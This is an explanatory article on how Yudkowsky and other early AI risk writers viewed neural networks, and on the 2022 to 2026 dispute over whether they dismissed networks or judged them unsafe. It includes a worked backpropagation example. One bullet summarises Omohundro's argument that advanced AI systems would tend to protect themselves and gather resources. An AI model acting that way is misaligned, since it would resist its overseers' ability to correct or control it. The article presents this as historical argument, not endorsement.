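# What Early AI Risk Writers Said About Neural Networks, and the Dispute Over It

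## Neural networks in the 2000s and the people who warned about AI

In the late 1990s and the 2000s, a few writers began to warn that artificial intelligence might surpass humans and do catastrophic harm. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher. They did most of their early work before neural networks had achieved much. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, whose connection strengths usually come from training on data.

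Since about 2020, critics and defenders of these writers have argued over what the older texts said about neural networks. On the dismissal reading, the writers predicted that networks would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to handle about as wide a range of intellectual tasks as humans can. On the danger reading, they objected to networks mainly as unsafe. On the neutral reading, they took no side on which method would succeed. The dispute is partly about history and partly about how far to trust these writers. Yudkowsky now holds that advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone if anyone builds it under present conditions, and people deciding how much weight to give that forecast look for a track record.

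### A very small network

Suppose a program has to decide whether an email is junk based on whether the text contains the word "free" (x₁, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no) and whether the sender is unknown (x₂, coded the same way). A programmer can write a rule that the email is junk if both are true. This is a simple example of symbolic AI, also called "good old-fashioned AI" or GOFAI, which is built from explicit symbols and hand-written rules.

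A network for the same job might have one middle unit and one output unit. The middle unit multiplies each input by a connection strength, or weight, and adds up the results. It passes the sum on if the sum is positive, and passes on zero otherwise. The output unit multiplies what it receives by a third weight:

h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂  
y = v·h

Any message with y above 0.5 goes to the junk folder. Suppose the weights start at the arbitrary values w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 0.3 and v = 0.5. For a message with both features, the middle unit gives h = 0.8 and the output is y = 0.4, so the message goes to the inbox. But a person has labelled this message as junk, so the output should have been 1.

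Training starts from that mistake. Take the error to be E = ½(y − 1)², which here is 0.18. Backpropagation is a way of working out how much each weight contributed to the error, starting at the output and moving backwards through the network with the chain rule of calculus:

- At the output, the error changes with y at the rate y − 1 = −0.6.
- For the last weight, multiply by what came into it: −0.6 × 0.8 = −0.48.
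- For the middle unit, multiply by the weight that leads out of it: −0.6 × 0.5 = −0.3.
- For each of the first two weights, multiply that −0.3 by its input, which is 1 in both cases, so both get −0.3.

The minus signs mean that raising any of the three weights would lower the error. Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its weights in the direction that reduces its error. With a step size of 0.5, the new weights are w₁ = 0.65, w₂ = 0.45 and v = 0.74. The same message now gets 0.74 × 1.10 = 0.81 and goes to junk. A message with only the word "free" gets 0.48, one with only an unknown sender gets 0.33, and one with neither gets 0. After one correction, the network sorts all four kinds of message as the hand-written rule does.

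However, the network contains only three numbers, with no explicit "and". Anyone can reconstruct its rule by trying all four possible messages, but this is impossible for a network that has millions of weights and takes the brightness of every dot in a photograph as input. Such a network is opaque, meaning that its makers cannot tell how it reaches its outputs. Much of the later dispute concerns this opacity, which results from the ordinary way of making networks and gets worse as they grow.

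Backpropagation has roots in the 1970s and became popular in the mid-1980s, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that it could train networks with middle layers. Its main advantage is that it takes little computation, since one backward pass yields the adjustment for every weight. Training many-layered networks on large amounts of data is now called deep learning.

### The old quarrel between the two styles

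Connectionism is the view that intelligence is best explained or built with networks of simple units. Its dispute with symbolic AI is much older than the dispute over Yudkowsky. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, described the state of the older dispute in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990) and criticized both sides. He wrote that symbolic programmers worked from the top down, starting with a commonsense account of a task and breaking it into parts until they could program each one. This worked well in narrow conditions. It could produce robots that assembled intricate machinery in a factory, but not robots that could help with the housework, because everyday life has too many exceptions for precise rules.

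Connectionists worked from the bottom up, starting with simple elements and looking for ways to connect them. They fell behind in the 1960s, partly because symbolic programming advanced so fast and partly because networks needed more memory and computing power than was available. By 1990, faster machines had made networks promising at recognising patterns, clustering data and retrieving knowledge. Minsky still found them far weaker at parsing sentences, causal analysis and reasoning towards a goal, and thought they lacked the structure to keep an adequate short-term memory. In his essay, he advised researchers to stop asking which approach was best and build systems that combined symbolic programs with networks.

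Some of that has dated badly. Large networks now parse sentences, write programs and carry out long chains of reasoning. But Minsky's harshest remarks were about the "weakly structured" networks of the day, and the essay also recommended designing networks that could learn various ways to represent knowledge. Whether modern systems refute Minsky or partly follow that advice depends on how much weight one gives these qualifications. Nearly every old remark about neural networks presents the same difficulty.

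Neural networks and symbolic AI never made up the whole field. By the 2000s researchers also had evolutionary programming, which develops programs through random variation and selection. They had support vector machines, which separate examples into classes by finding the widest gap between them, and various methods based on probability theory. So a writer who disliked neural networks in 2008 did not necessarily favor symbolic AI. Yudkowsky, for example, had rejected it by then.

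### What networks could do in 2008, and what they do now

Around 2008, the showpiece for neural networks was recognising handwritten digits. In a 2007 lecture at Google, Hinton explained a way to do this with a network whose layers narrowed to a few dozen units and then widened back to full size. He trained the network to reproduce the image it was given. Because everything had to pass through the narrow middle, the network had to find a compact way of describing the image. This stage needed no labels, so Hinton could use a great many images. Afterwards, a small ordinary network learned from labelled examples to match the activity in the narrow middle to the digits 0 to 9. Hinton could also run the system in reverse to produce an image of a particular digit.

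It worked, and networks did well on a few other tasks too, but reading digits is a long way from general intelligence. Some people who followed the field remember digit contests as a meagre return on decades of promises, with anything like AGI absurdly far off. Others remember Hinton's result as the first real leap in a long time. These recollections date from the 2020s, when everyone knew how successful neural networks had become, so they are not very good evidence of what a sensible observer would have thought in 2008. The big public successes came later. In 2012 a deep network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and in 2016 AlphaGo, a program built around deep networks, beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go.

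The leading AI systems of late 2026 are neural networks built with deep learning. Collier's September 2025 book review, *More Was Possible*, treated this as the plain difference between present AI and the hand-coded systems in Yudkowsky's old posts. Most of the leading systems use some form of the transformer, a 2017 design first used for language. The alignment researcher Quintin Pope pointed out that it can learn to recognise images or process audio with almost no modification, and used this to argue that the most powerful learning methods are simple and general (*My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, 2023).

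The term "neural network" has meant quite different systems at different times. Someone who used it in 2007 had in mind systems with a tiny fraction of the weights and data used today. It is often unclear from the texts whether a remark about those systems was also meant to cover anything people might later build on the same principle.

### The early writers and what they left behind

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. Collier recounts that its goal was at first to build a superintelligence rather than prevent one. Yudkowsky then grew more worried about the risks and changed the organisation's focus accordingly. It was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the 2000s, Yudkowsky called the kind of AI worth building "Friendly AI", meaning advanced AI that reliably keeps goals that are good for humans.

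Four others come up often in the dispute:

- Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who for many years led the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, was discussing machine superintelligence with Yudkowsky on a mailing list by 1998 and published the book *Superintelligence* in 2014.
- Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves and gather resources.
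- Shane Legg wrote a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, kept a blog about the prospects for AGI, and in 2010 co-founded DeepMind, the company behind AlphaGo.
- Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed in the early 2000s that AI should learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language and take that as its goal. Yudkowsky attacked the idea.

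Some of these people wanted to build AGI as well as warn about it, which affects how to read their remarks on method. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), by the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, collects some of the evidence about Yudkowsky. According to Garfinkel, Yudkowsky apparently expected in 2001 that a small team would reach AI beyond the human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The institute announced a new programming language, Flare, to help with the job. A long paper, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, set out a design theory, and by 2005 Yudkowsky was describing a successor theory that a few brilliant programmers might carry out. Garfinkel acknowledged choosing these examples because they looked bad, and having only skimmed or partly read the technical papers. The examples still establish that Yudkowsky had a rival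 research programme in the early 2000s, and someone with a rival programme might ignore neural networks simply because they aren't part of it.

The oldest texts are posts to mailing lists such as Extropians and SL4, where enthusiasts for radical future technology argued with one another, often at speed. The institute then published technical papers itself. From 2006, Yudkowsky wrote long series of essays for Overcoming Bias, a group blog, and most of these are now on LessWrong, the forum that grew out of it. A few pieces went through an editor, including Yudkowsky's chapter in the 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

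A sentence in an edited chapter is better evidence of a settled opinion than a retort in a comment thread. Retorts also lose their context easily. Comments on Overcoming Bias appeared in a single column that didn't show which comment replied to which, so a reader who finds a one-line reply by Yudkowsky today may have to work out which comment he was answering.

### Five things a remark about neural networks can be

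It is usually unclear what kind of statement a short remark is, yet people on all sides of the dispute quote such remarks as if it were obvious. A negative sentence about neural networks might be any of the following, and later events bear on each differently. The examples are invented.

| Kind of remark | Example | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability forecast: a claim about whether or when a method will produce intelligence | "Nobody will ever get a neural network to hold a conversation, however big they make it." | What networks go on to do, and by when |
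| Safety judgement: a claim about whether a method, if it works, can be made safe | "If a trained network ever gets that clever, nobody will be able to check what it is after." | Whether people can inspect and steer capable networks |
| Denial that resemblance to the brain explains anything | "Your program has a million units, about as many as a bee has neurons, and that is no reason to expect it to find flowers." | Whether the inference from brain to program is a good one |
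| Complaint about hype | "Salesmen have been announcing the neural revolution since I was at school." | What people promised in the past, and what they delivered |
| Choice of what to research | "I am spending my own years on methods I can prove things about." | The speaker's reasons, which may concern safety, talent or taste |

Only the first row contains a prediction that the success of deep learning could straightforwardly refute. Even there, being wrong about when networks would reach AGI is different from being wrong about whether they would. Someone who thought in 2008 that they would reach it in the 2090s was badly wrong about timing, if present trends continue, but had not dismissed the method.

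Human brains are networks of neurons and they are intelligent, so at least some networks can be intelligent. An early writer could accept this and still reject the claim that a particular program would be intelligent merely because it, too, had many connected units. Similarly, a plane with flapping wings might fly, but someone who expects it to fly merely because birds flap has not explained why it would, even if it does take off.

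The first two rows matter most. A capability forecast is an estimate of the probability that neural networks will reach general intelligence. A safety judgement is an estimate of the probability that, if they do, their builders will manage to make the result safe. Either probability can be high while the other is low. Someone who puts the first at 0.8 and the second at 0.1 thinks there is a 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 chance of a powerful network that nobody can make safe, and has excellent grounds for opposing the whole line of work. Someone who agrees entirely about safety but puts the first at 0.05 thinks that chance is only 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. Both might say "neural networks are unsafe", but the second person would be describing a danger they consider unlikely to arise.

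So a hostile remark may be evidence of a low opinion of what networks can do, but it does not establish one by itself. People who mock a method's enthusiasts more often than not expect little from the method, and people who expect a breakthrough tend not to sound bored by it. A complaint about hype can therefore reasonably lower one's estimate of how highly its author rated neural networks, even if the author made no forecast. How much it should do so is one of the main points on which the critics and the defenders disagree.

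### The main exchanges, 2022 to 2026

Much of the argument has taken place in comment threads, frequently under posts about some wider subject.

- 19 June 2022: Garfinkel posts the review of Yudkowsky's forecasting record on the Effective Altruism Forum, and some of the comments turn to Yudkowsky's early view of deep learning.
- 21 March 2023: Pope publishes the objections to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky. Commenters dispute the meaning of a 2008 passage about neural networks and the brain.
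- 30 March 2023: Yudkowsky discusses earlier expectations about transformers in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman.
- 14 November 2023: Bouchard (2023), in *When did Eliezer Yudkowsky change his mind about neural networks?*, puts that question to the readers of LessWrong.
- September 2025: Collier reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, in the magazine *Asterisk*. A reply, *Contra Collier on IABIED*, follows.
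- 18 January 2026: In an Effective Altruism Forum thread about MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a critic adds a correction to an earlier account of Facebook exchanges with Yudkowsky.

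## The case that Yudkowsky expected neural networks to fail

Critics who say Yudkowsky expected neural networks to fail rely on texts he wrote between 1998 and 2008. He does not state plainly in any passage they quote that neural networks will never reach general intelligence, so they have to infer the forecast. Roughly, they argue that he rejected connectionism outright when he was young and, a few years later, gave networks only a minor part in his own theory of AI. They say that in 2007 and 2008 he made fun of people who had high hopes for networks, and held that nobody would succeed in designing AI without first being able to explain intelligence. They add that people then built very capable AI from neural networks without that explanation.

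Some of the reasons Yudkowsky gave for avoiding neural networks concerned safety. But as he pointed out about his own critics in *Is That Your True Rejection?* (Yudkowsky, 2008), the reason people give for rejecting an idea often isn't what made them reject it. So it is fair to ask whether he also thought networks wouldn't work.

### "Flat wrong" (1998)

In September 1998, Emmanuel Charpentier suggested on the Extropians mailing list copying the brain's neural network. Charpentier thought artificial networks were so simple, yet so effective at some tasks, that one could easily predict that memory, analogy, imagination and intuition would emerge. Yudkowsky (1998) replied in *Classical AI vs. connectionism* that symbolic AI and connectionism were both "flat wrong". He wrote that thought does not magically materialise from manipulating symbols or inside a neural network, but "has to be programmed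 BY HAND with LOTS OF HARD WORK".

This is the closest thing in the dispute to a capability forecast. If people have to program thought by hand, then training a network won't produce it. The networks of the 2020s are direct evidence against that claim. A defender can point out that Yudkowsky defined connectionism rather narrowly, as the idea that people can't program intelligence explicitly and must catch it in a neural net instead. Someone could reject that idea and still accept that a net *could* catch it. But the lines about thought not materialising inside a network mostly rule out this defence, unless the reader puts a great deal of weight on the word "magically".

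Yudkowsky was promoting a design of his own, described in *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which was supposed to be neither symbolic nor connectionist but to have all the abilities that Charpentier attributed to networks. To show that such abilities could be programmed, he pointed to Copycat, Douglas Hofstadter's program for solving analogy puzzles, which breaks analogy into smaller operations.

Yudkowsky wrote this message three days after he turned 19. Ten years later, in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) looked back on his early errors, as he did in the rest of a series about his coming of age. The message is therefore good evidence of what he believed in 1998, but for his later views one has to check which of those beliefs he still held.

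By December 2008, Yudkowsky had moved far from the view he held at 19 about programming an AI by hand. He was debating Robin Hanson, the economist who had founded Overcoming Bias. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture. Yudkowsky replied by asking whether a growing baby isn't getting raw data, and wrote that the AI he pictured would start with substantially less built-in information than a baby has. Programmers would mostly supply its prior assumptions and some basic ways of reasoning, such as updating on evidence and tracking causes. It would work out much of the rest as it ran. This position puts him nearer to modern practice than Hanson was on the value of learning from data, but he still believed that the designers had to understand what they were building.

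### Generic but not general (2002)

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) is a long theoretical paper written for an edited book, so it carries more weight than the 1998 message. It treats intelligence as a "supersystem" of many specialised parts that depend on one another. Yudkowsky blamed the past failures of AI on "physics envy", by which he meant the search for one simple principle that would explain everything about the mind. He thought people had picked out a single feature of the brain, such as being parallel or distributed, and expected all of intelligence to follow from it.

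Yudkowsky listed neural networks among traditional methods, together with search trees, genetic algorithms and semantic nets (diagrams of concepts joined by labelled links). A programmer could use any of these without first building a lot of other machinery. He wrote that networks and evolutionary methods were not "generally intelligent" but "generically intelligent". A programmer could train them on any problem with "a sufficiently shallow fitness gradient relative to available computing power", which means roughly any problem where the path of improvements is gentle enough for the computer at hand. He thought they might help to shore up the early stages of a general AI but were no substitute for one.

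This gives real support to the dismissal reading. Yudkowsky had considered networks at some length and decided that they were useful tools. His theory also led him to expect a different kind of system, whose designers would plan a set of distinct subsystems from the start. Today's leading systems are much more uniform, and Pope's remark that transformers need almost no modification to handle images or sound counts directly against this sort of view. A defender could answer that training may produce specialised parts inside a large network, which would make it a supersystem. Even if so, gradient descent would have assembled those parts, whereas the paper is about what human designers should build.

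The clause about computing power fits the critics' case less well, because it sets no upper limit. As computers get faster, networks can be trained on a wider range of problems, and the sentence is consistent with that range eventually covering most of what humans can do. A deep learning enthusiast could have agreed with it. Yudkowsky, however, went on to insist that "genericity is not the same as generality", and he showed no interest in the possibility his wording had left open for networks.

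The paper also contains a joke that Yudkowsky later reused. Early enthusiasts had boasted that neural networks used the same parallel architecture as the human brain. He wrote that they should have claimed at most the architecture of an earthworm's brain, and that even this would have been wrong, given how complicated real neurons are.

### Ageing hippies (2007)

In *The "Outside the Box" Box*, a short essay on originality from 12 October 2007, Yudkowsky observed that people who try to think outside the box tend to arrive at the same place. He wrote that outsiders to AI arrived at neural networks, which they had been presenting as the brilliant new idea since backpropagation was invented in the 1970s. He added, "Still no general intelligence", and compared the idea's admirers to ageing hippies.

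One later commenter wrote that this opening had aged very poorly, and suspected that the attitude behind it was why people in AI safety failed to see AlphaGo coming. The opening does read badly now, but it makes little argument about neural networks. Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky wrote that truth and good design do not depend on novelty, since 2 + 2 = 4 even though everyone else thinks so too. The idea of neural networks was thirty years old and popular with people who knew little about it, but by that standard neither fact counts against it.

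That leaves the jibe about general intelligence, which works as a criticism only if thirty years without success are evidence. Yudkowsky probably treated that record as evidence, although he wrote in "Logical or Connectionist AI?", a November 2008 post, that he drew no particular conclusion from the raw fact.

Yudkowsky's remark "I'm no fan of neurons" comes from the comments on that 2008 post. He seems to have been answering someone with the username Marvin Minsky, who had defended *Perceptrons*, the real Minsky's 1969 book with Seymour Papert about the limits of simple networks. Yudkowsky added that his other posts might make this clearer. Critics think the addition matters because it suggests a standing attitude rather than a passing retort, and they are probably right. It is less clear what that attitude was. In the next post of the series, he suggested that neurons were just the material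 evolution was stuck with, and that an ordinary processor might suit the same mental work much better. That opinion of neurons is compatible with any opinion about gradient descent.

### Voodoo dolls and earthworms (2008)

In two posts from 2008, Yudkowsky attacked the argument that a program will be intelligent because it resembles the brain. In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he compared this reasoning to magic in which people pour water on the ground to make it rain. He wrote that the units in an artificial network resembled biological neurons about as closely as a ball bearing resembles a foot, and that earthworms have neurons too. In his view, making a computer out of a neural network and expecting it to think was no more sensible than shaping it like a little person and hoping it would walk. His one exception was a network as similar to human brains as those brains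 are to one another.

A critic in the 2023 thread under Pope's objections read the exception as a condition for being intelligent. If that is what Yudkowsky meant, the reasoning is plainly invalid, because finding one design with some property does not show that every other design with that property must closely resemble it. A defender replied that the exception is a condition for *inferring* intelligence from resemblance. On this reading, a network would have to be nearly identical to a brain before you could infer much about it from the brain's intelligence, but a less similar network might still turn out to be intelligent for other reasons. The defender's reading seems more likely to be right, because the whole post is about bad inferences.

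Another sentence in the post is harder to explain away. Yudkowsky challenged the builder of a network to explain, without mentioning brains, how the algorithm was going to output intelligence. He then wrote that "no one would succeed in designing Artificial Intelligence unless they could answer it". This is a claim about who will succeed, and it covers every method, including neural networks. The only other reading is a strained one that depends on the word "designing". Nobody designs the inner workings of a trained network, so perhaps the people who trained today's systems never designed an AI in his sense. The reading is strained because the passage was addressed to people who were trying to get AI from neural networks. A few paragraphs later, Yudkowsky imagined one of them announcing that intelligence would now emerge from a massively parallel, complicated network, and he followed the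 announcement with "And nothing happens".

His essay *Artificial Addition* (2007), which this post follows up, criticizes a similar idea. It describes a world in which nobody understands arithmetic but researchers still hope to build machines that can add. One of their hopeless proposals is to train neural networks, on the grounds that they can learn to do things without anyone knowing how. A later reader thought this was the opposite of predicting deep learning, "but only sort of". Networks in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer did not scale well, so researchers had to find better structures. But once they found one, they mostly took a general design and made it enormous.

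Readers were already arguing about what Yudkowsky meant in 2008, before hindsight could mislead them. One took him to mean that a neural network never gets at intelligence, the simplest form of the dismissal reading. Another called the post a strawman, arguing that hardly any researcher expected a vat of badly simulated neurons to become intelligent. In reply, Yudkowsky cited Artificial Development, a project that had raised millions of dollars, and recalled how popular "neurovoodoo" had been in the 1980s. He also wrote that he had nothing but respect for researchers who understood that gradient descent "is not magic and is good for some things but not others". Defenders can fairly take this as a sign that his target was hype, but it is also what one would expect from someone who thought gradient descent would remain a specialised tool, as he had in 2002.

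Another commenter doubted the logic of the post, arguing that if X and Y share one property and X also has a second, that is some evidence, though not proof, that Y has the second too. Brains were the only known intelligent things, and brains are networks. On this view, the resemblance should have made a sensible person think artificial networks more likely to achieve intelligence, and Yudkowsky's complaint that no law of nature guarantees the result misses the point. At least one later commenter argued that people were right to be optimistic about networks because of the brain.

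In *Failure by Analogy*, published in November, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that a network trained by backpropagation resembles biology about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim, and that such networks and brains share only "the spiderwebby look". He suggested that brains may work well because of the cumulative selection pressure that went into their design, and that being made of neurons may have nothing to do with it.

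Critics often quote this last suggestion, that brains work because of selection pressure, but it does not obviously support their case. If it is right, another process that applies enough pressure to a network might also produce something that works. Gradient descent on huge amounts of data is such a process. Yudkowsky didn't make this connection in the post, so he gets no credit for a prediction, but his hypothesis was more compatible with deep learning than its tone suggests.

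### Five ways to avoid understanding intelligence

*Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, published on 7 December 2008, opens with a conversation Yudkowsky remembered having with a nontechnical man. The man asks whether Yudkowsky is using neural networks for his AI, and Yudkowsky answers "emphatically not". The man protests that networks are wonderful because they solve problems and nobody has any idea how. Yudkowsky replies that people's ignorance of how a network works can't be what makes it work, and that it is bad not to know how your AI works. He adds that even if somebody could build an AI that way, they would have no grounds for predicting a good outcome.

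A defender in the 2023 thread thought it significant that Yudkowsky never answered "No, they don't". He let the claim that networks solve problems stand and objected to the ignorance. That is a good point about the opening lines, but there is more to the essay than these. It goes on to list five ways in which people hoped to get AI without understanding intelligence:

1. Work out how many operations the brain performs per second, buy a supercomputer to match, and run the most advanced neural network algorithms on it.
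2. Wait for intelligence to emerge from the internet once it is big and complex enough.
3. Program a computer with a vast number of common-sense facts.
4. Scan the human brain in detail and duplicate its parts.
5. Evolve an AI with a really huge amount of computing power, since natural selection produced the brain.

Yudkowsky called the belief that one can build AI without understanding it "not necessarily false". He thought the fourth and fifth methods would eventually work, given enough time and resources, although evolution might require a computer the size of the Moon. He did not say this about the supercomputer running neural networks.

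Critics naturally take this silence about the first three methods as a sign of doubt. If a friend lists five restaurants and says the last two are sure to be open, you infer that your friend has doubts about the other three. But having doubts is weaker than expecting failure. The critic who pressed this inference hardest conceded having underplayed the hint that the first three methods might work, but still found the tone extremely sceptical.

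The first method closely resembles what AI companies later did. One defender argued that Yudkowsky doubted only big networks that run a fixed algorithm, not those that learn new algorithms through gradient descent. But backpropagation was the standard way to train networks in 2008, and he had mentioned "gradient-optimization" networks three weeks earlier. "The most advanced available neural network algorithms" would surely have included some that learn.

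People also made serious forecasts along the lines of the first method. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the computing power of machines with that of the brain and forecast human equivalence in 40 years, which would be 2028. A commenter who reviewed such forecasts found that they tended to give dates in the 2020s or 2030s, and thought they now compared well with the results of any other method. Their success can be overrated, since Moravec expected engineers to learn a good deal from the brain itself, and a rough date from a hardware trend does not explain how to build anything. Even so, Yudkowsky had listed this general approach among ways to fool yourself, and it did better than he gave readers reason to expect.

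A commenter made the obvious objection well before the dispute of the 2020s. In December 2012, a few months after a deep network won the image-recognition contest, MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* put the essay up for a second discussion. The commenter, buybuydandavis, disputed the claim that actual progress requires truly understanding what you are trying to make, writing that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that nobody understands, and that they work and outperform other methods. The commenter added that it was fine for Yudkowsky to have beliefs about what would probably work, but that he was stating them as certainties.

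### Does a flying machine need a theory of flight?

Later in the same conversation, the man suggests scanning a brain and building a copy of it neuron by neuron. Yudkowsky replies that it is hard to build a flying machine when all you understand about flight is that "birds magically fly". He says you need the concept of aerodynamic lift to see how something can fly without being exactly like a bird.

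This is the most important passage for the dismissal reading because the flying-machine line is about whether the machine can fly at all. According to the critic who raised it in 2023, the line makes theory a precondition for capability. People went on to build capable systems without the theory. If Yudkowsky's only complaint about opaque methods was that they are dangerous, the success of deep learning does not count against him.

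The context weakens this quite a lot. Yudkowsky was answering a proposal to copy the brain, the fourth method on his list, which he says will eventually work. He also expected evolution to work, though it involves no understanding. So he must have meant that a method without a theory is hard, not that it is bound to fail. Near the end of the essay he describes working without insight as "difficult and tedious and annoying". He had gone further earlier that year in *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, which says flatly that no one would succeed without an explanation.

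A weaker version of the premise is still plausible. Perhaps Yudkowsky thought that methods without theory would eventually work, but so inefficiently that people would find the theory first. Other remarks fit this view well. In a comment to Hanson from this period, the writer, apparently Yudkowsky, grants that copying a whole brain might be physically possible but advises against putting venture capital into a flying machine that emulates a bird. The writer then adds, "Also there's the destroy-the-world issue". The word "also" suggests that the safety objection was additional to a practical one.

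In a 2011 debate with Hanson at the trading firm Jane Street, Yudkowsky guessed that people would have to understand about ten more insights into the nature of intelligence before they could build it, each the size of Judea Pearl's work on cause and effect. He said the number was definitely not one or a thousand, and probably not a hundred. The inventions behind deep learning, such as the transformer, don't fit this description very well, though a defender might want to count them towards the ten. Engineers could use the transformer for years without anyone being able to explain what the resulting networks had learned.

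The critic who raised the flying-machine line tested the modest version, as a general claim about invention, against the history of flight. People had watched birds, insects, leaves, arrows and smoke move through the air for thousands of years before the Montgolfier brothers noticed that fabric floats over a fire and built balloons. The brothers wrongly thought that smoke, rather than heat, made the balloons rise, but the balloons flew anyway. The critic suggested reversing Yudkowsky's sentence to say that it is hard to arrive at a concept of lift until you have observed many things that fly.

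The Wright brothers are a more contested case, because Yudkowsky had used them as an example himself. In *Failure by Analogy* he wrote that they calculated their plane would fly before it flew, and that their calculations took no account of its resemblance to a bird. A commenter replied that their central innovation was steering by twisting the wings, which they copied directly from birds with almost no aerodynamic calculation. They gathered existing designs from the Smithsonian Institution, built a wind tunnel and ran many tests. The published tables of aerodynamic data were so unreliable that the brothers had to discard them and take their own measurements.

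A defender accepted most of this as a useful correction but thought it compatible with Yudkowsky's argument, since the Wrights trusted their plane because they had tested its parts, not because it looked like a bird. The commenter replied that the main difficulty was controlling the plane, not keeping it in the air, which other people's gliders could already do, and that the brothers took both their idea for control and their confidence in it from birds.

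Neither example shows that people can build a flying machine in complete ignorance. The Wrights knew a lot by 1903, most of it from measurement. Deep learning engineers seem to be in a rather similar position. They have no accepted theory of intelligence, but they know from long experience which designs train well and what gains more data tends to bring. One commenter complained that LessWrong has always underestimated this kind of knowledge, and that people there had gone from believing that networks can't work because nobody understands them to believing that nobody can trust them for the same reason.

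How much the line about birds bears on deep learning depends on how strictly one reads it. Read strictly, it describes someone who knows nothing about flight except that birds do it. The claim is then true but has little bearing on deep learning, whose engineers know much more than that. The critic who brought it up considered this reading and rejected it, on the grounds that it would make the claim uninteresting and that Yudkowsky is never uninteresting. A broader reading is that builders need something like the concept of lift before they can make any progress. That claim does bear on deep learning, and experience has counted against it.

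Another defence, which has some force, is that gradient descent, rather than human engineers, built most of the abilities of a modern network. It did so without understanding anything, and it needed enormous amounts of data and computing power. Perhaps Yudkowsky would have predicted this about building without understanding, and he did predict that it would take a lot of resources. But the relevant comparison is with the alternative he recommended, and gradient descent produced highly capable systems while the ten insights were still missing.

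### Turner's quotations and the replies

The alignment researcher Alex Turner put several of these passages side by side in a comment thread under the 2007 essay on originality. By then a defender had already replied to the complaint that the essay's opening had aged poorly. The defender argued that the "neural networks" of that essay did not make AlphaGo. Nearly all the difficulty lay in finding the right architecture and buying computers fast enough to train it, and in 2007 the big successes were still four or five years away. The defender compared the situation to model-based reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how its surroundings behave and plans accordingly. For years, the defender said, everybody knew it was the next step but nobody could write an algorithm that performed well, so an outsider who only named the right field had not contributed much.

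Turner thought this avoided the basic lesson, which was that part of the essay makes fun of people who were excited about neural networks, networks then did extremely well, and Yudkowsky was wrong. The defender found that simplistic, arguing that Yudkowsky was mocking people with crude ideas and had written enthusiastically in "Logical or Connectionist AI?" about a robot that ran on a neural network. Another participant pointed out that this network had about twenty neurons, each with its own name and equation, and that its builders knew exactly how it worked, so liking the robot did not show that Yudkowsky liked large networks that nobody understands.

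Turner then quoted Yudkowsky's remarks about the ageing hippies, being no fan of neurons, the builder for whom nothing happens, and the earthworm and voodoo doll. He asked readers how likely Yudkowsky would be to write each one if he expected neural networks to work, and how likely if he didn't. This is a sensible way to treat the evidence. None of the remarks is a forecast, but all of them are easier to imagine coming from a sceptic. However, they are not four independent pieces of evidence, because the same person was making much the same joke within about a year.

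The defender also suggested that if Yudkowsky had seen the promise of networks, he might have kept quiet because he would have worried about whether anyone could make them safe. Turner replied that someone hiding a dangerous idea can simply not mention it, and has no need to publish essays ridiculing it. Pretending to expect little from networks would also have been dishonest. Yudkowsky could have kept his prediction secret and still gotten credit later by publishing a hash of it, a short code computed from a text that lets the author prove afterwards what the text was. Nobody in the exchange produced a hash from Yudkowsky.

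Their positions ended up fairly close. The defender denied having claimed that Yudkowsky anticipated the deep learning revolution, and said the quotations would not support that claim. The defender's point was only that getting from the networks of 2007 to today's required other things as well. Turner agreed but found this trivial, because even enthusiasts don't expect AGI from experiments that have already failed to produce it. Turner thought the important question was whether a whole direction of research looked promising.

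The defender also granted that point and conceded that the texts are evidence against Yudkowsky's research taste about what will work, but did not concede the same about his taste in which systems people can make safe. The concession seems right. The enthusiasts of 2007 did not have a working plan, since researchers still had to find better architectures and wait for faster computers. But those improvements advanced the approach the enthusiasts were recommending, and Yudkowsky was advising people to pursue a different one.

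## The case that neural networks were seen as powerful but unsafe

Yudkowsky objected to neural networks on safety grounds before he wrote the mocking posts of 2007 and 2008. His main statement of the objection is in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter he wrote in 2006 for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). The case that he saw neural networks as powerful but unsafe relies mainly on one passage in the chapter about how to make progress towards Friendly AI.

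He wrote there that neural networks and evolutionary programming had grown more powerful through decades of slow improvement. But he considered neural networks opaque, because their users had no idea how they reached decisions, and he thought this would be hard to change. He added that the networks' inventors had not been thinking about the long-term problems of Friendly AI. He objected that evolutionary programming produces code that mostly does what programmers want under the conditions they tested, but may also do things they didn't ask for.

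Yudkowsky concluded that the most powerful techniques of the day were basically incompatible with Friendly AI as he understood it. He compared this to the Y2K problem, in which programmers who hadn't thought about the year 2000 left their successors with a very expensive repair. His "nightmare scenario" was that people would end up with mature, powerful, publicly available techniques that together produce unfriendly AI. Using them to build Friendly AI would require "redoing the last three decades of AI work from scratch".

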